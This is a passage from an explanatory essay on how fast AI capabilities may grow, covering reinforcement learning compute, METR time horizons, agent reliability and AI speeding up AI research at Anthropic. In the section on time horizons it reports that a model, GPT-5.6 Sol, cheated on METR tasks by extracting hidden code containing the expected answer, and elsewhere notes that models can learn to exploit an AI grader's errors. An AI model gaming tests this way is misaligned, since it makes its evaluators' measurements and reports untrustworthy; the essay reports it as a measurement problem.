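Reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as the total, which Todd estimates grows fourfold a year. If Ord's slope is right, raising a model's score from 20% to 80% on a test like AIME through extra reinforcement learning compute alone would take a 10,000-fold increase, or between six and seven years at that pace.

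Ord's estimate of the slope may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he based it on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In one experiment, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the method DeepSeek had used, although the experiment was far smaller than the training of o1 or o3. If the same improvement held for the largest models, a hundredfold increase in compute would produce the same gain as Ord's 10,000-fold increase and would take a little over three years.

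Ord expected at most one more jump from cheap reinforcement learning after GPT-5, and feared that companies might then no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence. The mathematical progress of 2026 suggests that this fear was wrong. OpenAI finds that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, so longer thinking does not fully explain the progress.

But no 2026 measurement establishes how much performance improves as companies add compute for this kind of training. Larger pretraining runs, better methods and a wider range of practice problems could all have contributed to the gains, and the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for each. The arithmetic about growth is more reliable. Companies can't repeat the increase in this training's share of compute from a tiny fraction to more than half, so future gains will depend more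 on better methods and on growth in total training compute.

### Does the skill carry over to other work?

Success in mathematics and programming leads to AGI only if it helps with work that is harder to check. Optimists propose two main ways this could happen.

The first is that models learn general habits of reasoning. A model that has learned to break a problem into parts, test its assumptions and abandon a failing approach could do the same with a contract or a budget. There is little direct evidence for this. Todd cites the podcaster Nathan Labenz's observation that o1 improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI did not seem to have trained it for that. This was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't be sure what o1 was trained on.

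Skill doesn't seem to spread evenly, even between subjects with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score, 164, but a higher software engineering score, 167. These gaps are modest and don't rule out shared reasoning habits, but they suggest that a company's choice of training problems matters.

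The second proposal is to use AI models as graders. Judging a business plan is often easier than writing one, so a model could score many plans and training could reinforce the best. Companies could instead train on real results, such as a product's sales, but each result would take months to arrive.

An AI grader's mistakes matter most when the model it is grading is weak. Suppose a grader approves 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If only 1% of the plans are good, out of 1,000 it will approve about ten good plans and 99 bad ones, and training will mostly reinforce bad work. If half the plans are good, about 90% of those it approves will be good. A model therefore needs to be fairly competent before an imperfect grader can help it much. Training can also teach a model to exploit the kinds of errors the grader misses, which is far harder to do with a Lean proof checker.

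Todd's indirect evidence for AI graders is that models have been improving at work that is hard to check, though they remain much worse at it than at mathematics. That improvement could also come from larger pretraining runs or general reasoning habits.

A company could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of a model only on mathematics and programming, training another with AI graders as well, and comparing both with the original on open-ended work. Wiblin suspects that the leading companies already know from their own experiments how far skills carry over. As of July 2026, he had not found a company that had published the answer.

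## Longer thinking and agents that carry out long tasks

Pretraining and reinforcement learning improve a model before anyone uses it. The other two routes get more out of the finished model, either by letting it think longer about each question or by building an agent around it that works on a task for hours. Neither helps much unless training has already made the model fairly good, because a weak model with more time mostly makes more mistakes.

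### Thinking for longer

A model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each. If it has to answer immediately, it can do very little calculation on a hard question. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do more calculation and build on intermediate results, as a person does with pencil and paper.

The gains from longer thinking can be large, as o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition showed, but the company has to pay for that thinking every time someone asks a question. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* contrasts this with training, whose cost a company can spread over all later use. The value of an answer therefore limits how much thinking time is worth paying for.

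A model can also try the same question several times. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Someone still has to find a correct attempt, which is easy for a computer program with automatic tests. For a question with a numerical answer, picking the most common answer often works, provided the wrong answers differ from one another. For a business plan, the user has to read and compare all ten attempts.

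Repeated attempts also help little when a problem is far beyond the model's ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra made 172 failed attempts at some of Erdős's unsolved problems.

### How an agent works

An ordinary program called a scaffold connects an agent's model to its tools. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its payroll software sometimes deducts tax twice. The agent works in a loop:

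1. **Plan.** The model decides to reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, fix it and test the fix.
2. **Act.** The model writes a command that runs the software on a sample employee, and the scaffold carries it out.
3. **Observe.** The scaffold adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. **Revise.** The sample employee paid the right tax, so the model tries one who changed jobs in the middle of the month.

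The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The model's parameters normally don't change, so it can use what it learns during the task only if that information is in the text it reads. On a long task, this text reaches its length limit, and the agent has to replace older material with notes. If the notes leave out an important fact, the agent may have to find it again.

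The choice of scaffold, the system that runs an agent, can affect the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under two scaffolds. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the older one, while the other three models showed no clear difference.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard for agents for the same reason that long problems held back early reinforcement learning. If any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success shrinks with every step. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

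| Success rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Less than 0.01% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | About 690 steps |

Each time an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can handle tasks about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it could let an agent that works for an hour work for a day.

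Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. One that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors is effectively 99% reliable on each step. But the calculation treats every step as equally hard. If one step requires something the agent cannot do at all, the agent will fail however reliable it is on the other 19.

### Teams of agents

Several agents can share a task, often with one dividing up the work and combining the results. The most obvious benefit is speed. Suppose a project involves 100 hours of work, of which 80 can be split up. Twenty agents could do that part in four hours, so the project would take 24 hours. Even a million agents could not finish it in less than 20 hours, because the other 20 hours of work have to happen in order.

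Teams of agents can also explore several approaches at once, and one agent can review another's work. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a reviewer that fixes eight out of ten errors would raise that to 98%, and the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right from 12% to 67%. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, since copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors.

People still direct much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers running several coding agents at once, while people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

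### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. It refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works, which may be much less.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method that METR used until this year. Its 228 tasks were mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. METR recruited software engineers to attempt them, typically about four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It could not get usable timings for 29% of tasks, so it relied on an expert's figure for those.

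METR then ran each model on the tasks several times, marked the results automatically and fitted a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time that people need for the task.
- α reflects the model's overall ability.
- β sets how quickly its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which p is 0.8. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong.

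Those two readings determine the whole curve. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about half a minute. So a model with a two-hour time horizon is still far from able to take over every two-hour job.

The gap between the two time horizons also shows that a task's length isn't the only thing that affects whether an agent succeeds. If an agent had the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50% time horizon would be about three times its 80% one. GPT-5's was five and a half times as long, so some short tasks must have been unusually hard for it and some long ones unusually easy.

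### How fast time horizons are growing

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later estimates show faster doubling. The first three rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, and the last comes from its November update.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
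| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months, or 110 days | 10-fold |

Progress clearly sped up after 2023, but it is hard to tell by how much. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed others. These changes alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to about 12.

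METR was also running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The January version of the task set included 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating can also make time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

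In November, METR updated its time-horizon measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

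The exponential trend has therefore continued into much longer tasks. There is less evidence that it is still speeding up, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than January's estimate for models since 2024.

### When could an agent do a month of work?

The length of task an agent can complete with 80% success is a better starting point than the 50% length for judging whether a company could rely on the agent. In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd puts the 80% length at about three hours for the best models in September 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.8 doublings. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, would take 9.4.

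| If the time horizon doubles every | A month of work at 80% success | A year of work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 12 months | Mid-2032 | Early 2036 |

At the current pace, agents would complete month-long software tasks fairly reliably within two years. If task length went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach that point about a year and a half later. The last row only illustrates a sharper slowdown.

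A slowdown is plausible. The faster growth since 2024 coincided with companies shifting a large share of their training compute to reinforcement learning, a shift they cannot repeat. But better methods, larger models or AI help with research could keep the pace up.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the best models in September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than a METR measurement. If that were right and the current pace continued, an agent could do a month of work by mid-2027. But Naam presents the figure to show how far such estimates are from what agents achieve in real jobs.

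### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's original tasks came with full instructions, and a program could mark the result. Ordinary work is often less tidy. A manager may give vague instructions, only a colleague may know the necessary information, and it may take weeks to find out whether the result was good.

AI has also improved unusually fast on the kind of work that METR tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

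Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents' success varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The best models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take a person a week.

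The difference is just as striking at 80% success. The ratios Naam gives imply a time horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. His headline comparison is that OpenAI's figure is 133 times shorter than the benchmark trend, but this relies on his 26.7-hour reconstruction. OpenAI's figure is still 15 times shorter than Todd's figure of three hours.

Some of the failures may have little to do with ability. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete, no agent could reach an 80% success rate. OpenAI's own figures offer some support for this. Its agents succeed close to 50% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. That gap is so wide that something other than task length must cause many of the failures.

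A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would delay the dates in the table without changing the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a fifteenfold gap means a delay of about 14 months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and extrapolating from the benchmark would be little help in predicting when agents could do ordinary jobs. But four months is a short period, and employees may have given their agents messier tasks as the agents improved.

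### Were the people unusually slow?

The engineers METR timed were skilled but generally new to the code they were working on. An employee who had maintained it for years might finish much sooner, so a "two-hour task" could take half an hour for the person an AI company wants to replace.

This makes time horizons look longer than they would if measured against experienced employees, but it needn't affect the growth rate. If an insider were five times faster on every task, all the time horizons would shrink to a fifth of their length. Reaching any given length would then take 2.3 more doublings, or about eight months at the current pace. The insider's advantage may well be smaller on longer tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code.

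### What a 50% success rate can hide

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and never the rest. Retrying a failed task helps in the first case but only wastes money in the second.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes Claude Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model completed four reliably and ten some of the time, but never completed the other five.

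The author still thought that the model's measured time horizon understated its ability. Agents had also done some very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, though not perfectly. With ten months of 2026 left, the author no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The week-long tasks in METR's November update suggest the author was right.

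Requiring an 80% success rate is more demanding, but that rate is also an average over easy and hard tasks. Before relying on an agent, a company would still need to know which tasks the agent fails at and whether anyone would notice the failures.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

Time horizons are usually charted on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether these steps are equally difficult for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. METR's analysis used a straight line to relate a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, and they replaced that line with a flexible curve.

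Researchers found that task difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A small improvement in a model could therefore raise its time horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. Their method also predicted results outside the data used to fit it better than METR's method did.

This probably exaggerates how much models improved as they crossed that range. METR put GPT-4o, from 2024, at about six minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at more than five hours. Some of the very fast growth since 2024 may reflect the flat stretch.

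Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and the best models' horizons are now well past 30 minutes. Forecasting is hard because there could be another stretch of task lengths over which difficulty stays flat or rises steeply. METR's old task set had too few long tasks to rule that out. If difficulty rises sharply somewhere between a week of work and a month, the next few doublings will take longer than the last few.

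### Are companies simply paying for longer time horizons?

Ord worries that the trend could be misleading if agents' costs grow faster than their time horizons. Suppose time horizons triple in a year while the cost of running an agent rises ninefold. The agent can do longer tasks, but it costs three times as much to do what a person does in an hour. If that continued, the agent would eventually cost more than a person doing the same work.

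Redwood Research distinguishes two possible reasons for the rising cost of running AI agents. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may cost more to run on tasks of the same size. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human workers.

METR's data support the first explanation. When models complete tasks close to their 50% time horizon, inference typically costs about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not risen as models have improved. Time horizons still double about every three months when inference spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

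Ord divided the budget a model needed to approach its best time horizon by that time horizon, and found that hourly costs were rising. This method overstates the cost of typical tasks, because much of the budget goes on far longer tasks. GPT-5, for example, needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of between one and two hours, but when it completed tasks of that length, the median cost was $1.29.

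The 3% figure covers only successful attempts, which may be cheaper than failed ones, and it comes from METR's older tasks, not the week-long ones it added in November. It also leaves out the cost of having people check the work. If an agent succeeds half the time, a company will need two attempts on average, which brings the cost to about 6% of the human cost if failures cost the same as successes. If checking each attempt takes a tenth of the time the task would take a person, that adds another 20%. The total is still only about a quarter of the human cost, but most of it pays for human checking.

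Costs look less favourable when a task has no fixed end point. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which people and an agent would make equal progress on the same problem. An agent may improve a program quickly for the first few hundred dollars and then run out of useful ideas, while human engineers start slowly and keep finding improvements. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results "underwhelming", but adds that the newest models could change the picture.

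## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their agents to help build their next models. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, each generation could make the next one arrive sooner. This feedback loop would speed up the four routes without replacing any of them. It is the main reason some forecasters expect faster progress than past trends imply.

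Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's development work has changed. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Then chatbots supplied short snippets, and later coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last step would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

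The loop could matter long before then. An assistant that makes researchers 50% more productive helps them finish the next model sooner, even if people still make every decision. What happens after that depends on how much each better model speeds up research and how much harder each further improvement is to find.

### Faster coding and faster research

Suppose a researcher spends ten days of a 20-day project writing code and the other ten reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes one day and the whole project takes 11, so the research is about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other ten days of work would remain.

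The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

where c is the share of time spent on coding and s is how many times faster the coding becomes. If coding were 80% of the work, the same tenfold improvement would make research 3.6 times faster.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per person as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

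Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code would increase research output as a whole. If coding is half the work, a standard economic model calculates output by multiplying the square roots of two inputs, code and everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. The 20-day example has a lower limit of two because it assumes every project needs a fixed amount of code. In Kwa's model, researchers can substitute extra code for some of the other work, for instance by testing more versions of an idea.

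Kwa assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold and research would be twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates like these start from what employees do, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment,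 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

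The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

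#### A single jump or a lasting change?

Anthropic's public models were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) points out that METR's newer evidence made it possible to check whether the change went further.

The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), finds that recent internal models raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), replots METR's data and finds that a jump at Mythos also fits well, provided progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. So the jump may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

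#### How much of it is due to AI?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

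A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, compares the companies on Epoch's public index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup.

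This would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. OpenAI's speed-up came during METR's baseline period, so including it makes the earlier trend steeper and the later acceleration smaller. METR's account allows for other causes in late 2025, so it is compatible with part of this explanation. The dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then.

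Outsiders can't settle that dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where information was missing, but it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, so readers must largely trust METR on the 80% figure, although there is public evidence for the 1.9 figure.

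#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. The company crosses it if its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company was becoming less certain about the risks. The private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a speedup of more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that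 Anthropic's models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Why staff surveys give higher numbers

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

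People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. METR (2025) ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on software they already knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use early-2025 AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and found that developers were 4% to 20% faster with AI. METR thinks this result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Agents also make such trials harder to run. A developer can start a second task while an agent works on the first, so time per task no longer measures total output.

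The developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true speed-up of two into a reported speed-up of about three, not 12. Much of the gap between two and 12 probably comes from which question people are answering.

Reported speed-ups can overstate what AI adds when people count tasks they would not have done without it. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a set of charts in one hour instead of ten, and naturally reports a tenfold speed-up. If the charts were worth only two hours' work, the engineer would not have made them without AI, and AI has doubled the value of that hour. People also do more of the tasks that AI makes quick, so an employee who now makes charts all day will feel extremely fast.

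Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test. If AI tools speed up work fourfold, Anthropic should be just as happy to give them up in exchange for all its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about that size in April, but the post calls it very unlikely that the tools were worth that much.

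Survey design can add further errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

The published estimates measure several different things, so they do not have to agree:

| Evidence | What it measures | Speed compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Experienced developers' time per task | 0.84 times |
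| METR's follow-up, published February 2026 | Developers' time per task with newer tools | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Kwa's calculation, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic researchers' output, inferred from code | 2.83 times |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Employees' own estimates | 4 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Employees' own estimates, with the best internal model | About 12 times |

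METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they used to does not belong in this table, because faster employees are only one cause of better models.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a very large gain for researchers could produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment.

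Her argument starts from effective compute, which Todd estimates grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from computing power and threefold from algorithms. Doubling that pace would mean 144-fold growth (12 × 12) a year. If computing power still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 36-fold, which is 3.3 times as many doublings per year as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times as many.

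Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the required increase at four to nine times. She then raises it to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

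Cotra notes that this is close to the factor of 12 that employees reported. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the required labour depends heavily on the exact acceleration. The table repeats the calculation with Todd's growth rates but leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress compared with before | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required research labour |
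|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.63 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 1.9 times | 3.0 times | 9.2 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 10.6 times |

All of these calculations assume that AI caused the whole acceleration. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the last figure would fall from 10.6 to about 8. The public evidence therefore can't show whether a company's researchers are four times or ten times as productive.

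### A forecast based on uplift

The AI Futures Project uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, to forecast its automated coder milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple model with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding at leading companies today, how quickly that benefit doubles, and how large it must become before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI.

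months to the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

The formula subtracts one because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. At an uplift of two, AI has added one engineer's worth of work per engineer, and at an uplift of 20 it has added 19.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

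| Change | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Target uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Target uplift of 100 instead of 20 | 33 | May 2029 |

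The required uplift has little effect on when the automated coder arrives. Raising it to 100 would delay the arrival by only a year. The doubling time matters much more, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. With the lower present uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months, the automated coder would not arrive until early 2032.

The doubling time is also hard to measure. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the growth was slower.

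Surveys can give the correct doubling time even if employees exaggerate AI's benefit, as long as they exaggerate by a constant factor, for example by always reporting three times the true benefit. The doubling time will be wrong if employees exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, or if they increasingly use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped.

Lifland and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons and on revenue give similar dates. But the three methods are not fully independent. Each estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the same larger model then estimates when companies will reach that amount. An error in that model would affect all three dates. They also assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, and their full forecasts span a far wider range than a single date suggests.

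If Cotra's tenfold estimate for October were correct and applied to coding, the same formula would bring the date for an automated coder much closer, to around March 2027, or about five months away. Such a large change is a good reason to want firmer evidence for the tenfold figure before relying on it.

### What could slow the loop

#### Experiments need compute

An agent can set up an experiment in an afternoon, but running it still means waiting for chips. The ideas in a new model also bring no benefit until the model has been trained. Lifland and colleagues recently added the training delay to their forecasting model, which reduced the estimated chance of very fast progress after the automated coder arrives.

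Companies can ease a shortage of compute by buying more chips, testing ideas on smaller models and using agents to make their code more efficient. But some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so small tests can't replace all the expensive ones.

#### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied research productivity across several industries. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chip industry kept up that pace by increasing its number of researchers to more than 18 times the early-1970s level.

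AI research could follow the same pattern, but AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. Whether that faster growth is enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much compute is available for experiments.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months and leads to AI that doubles total research labour. The table shows how long the second doubling would take. The last column uses Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

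| Work needed for the second doubling, compared with the first | If only labour matters | If compute for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 21 months |

In the middle row, the loop speeds up if progress depends only on labour, but slows down if there is no extra compute for experiments. Scarce compute and the growing difficulty of research reinforce each other, so that difficulty will slow a company down much sooner if it is short of chips.

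Cotra adds that a faster pace of research is harder to maintain than to reach. A company working twice as fast also reaches the difficult ideas twice as fast, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding is the best available reply to both objections because METR's staff saw internal data that no outsider had seen before. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

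#### Research judgement may lag behind

Someone has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If those decisions take 10% of research time and AI can't speed them up, research can become at most ten times faster, even if agents do everything else instantly. Cotra thinks Anthropic may already need a speed-up of about that size.

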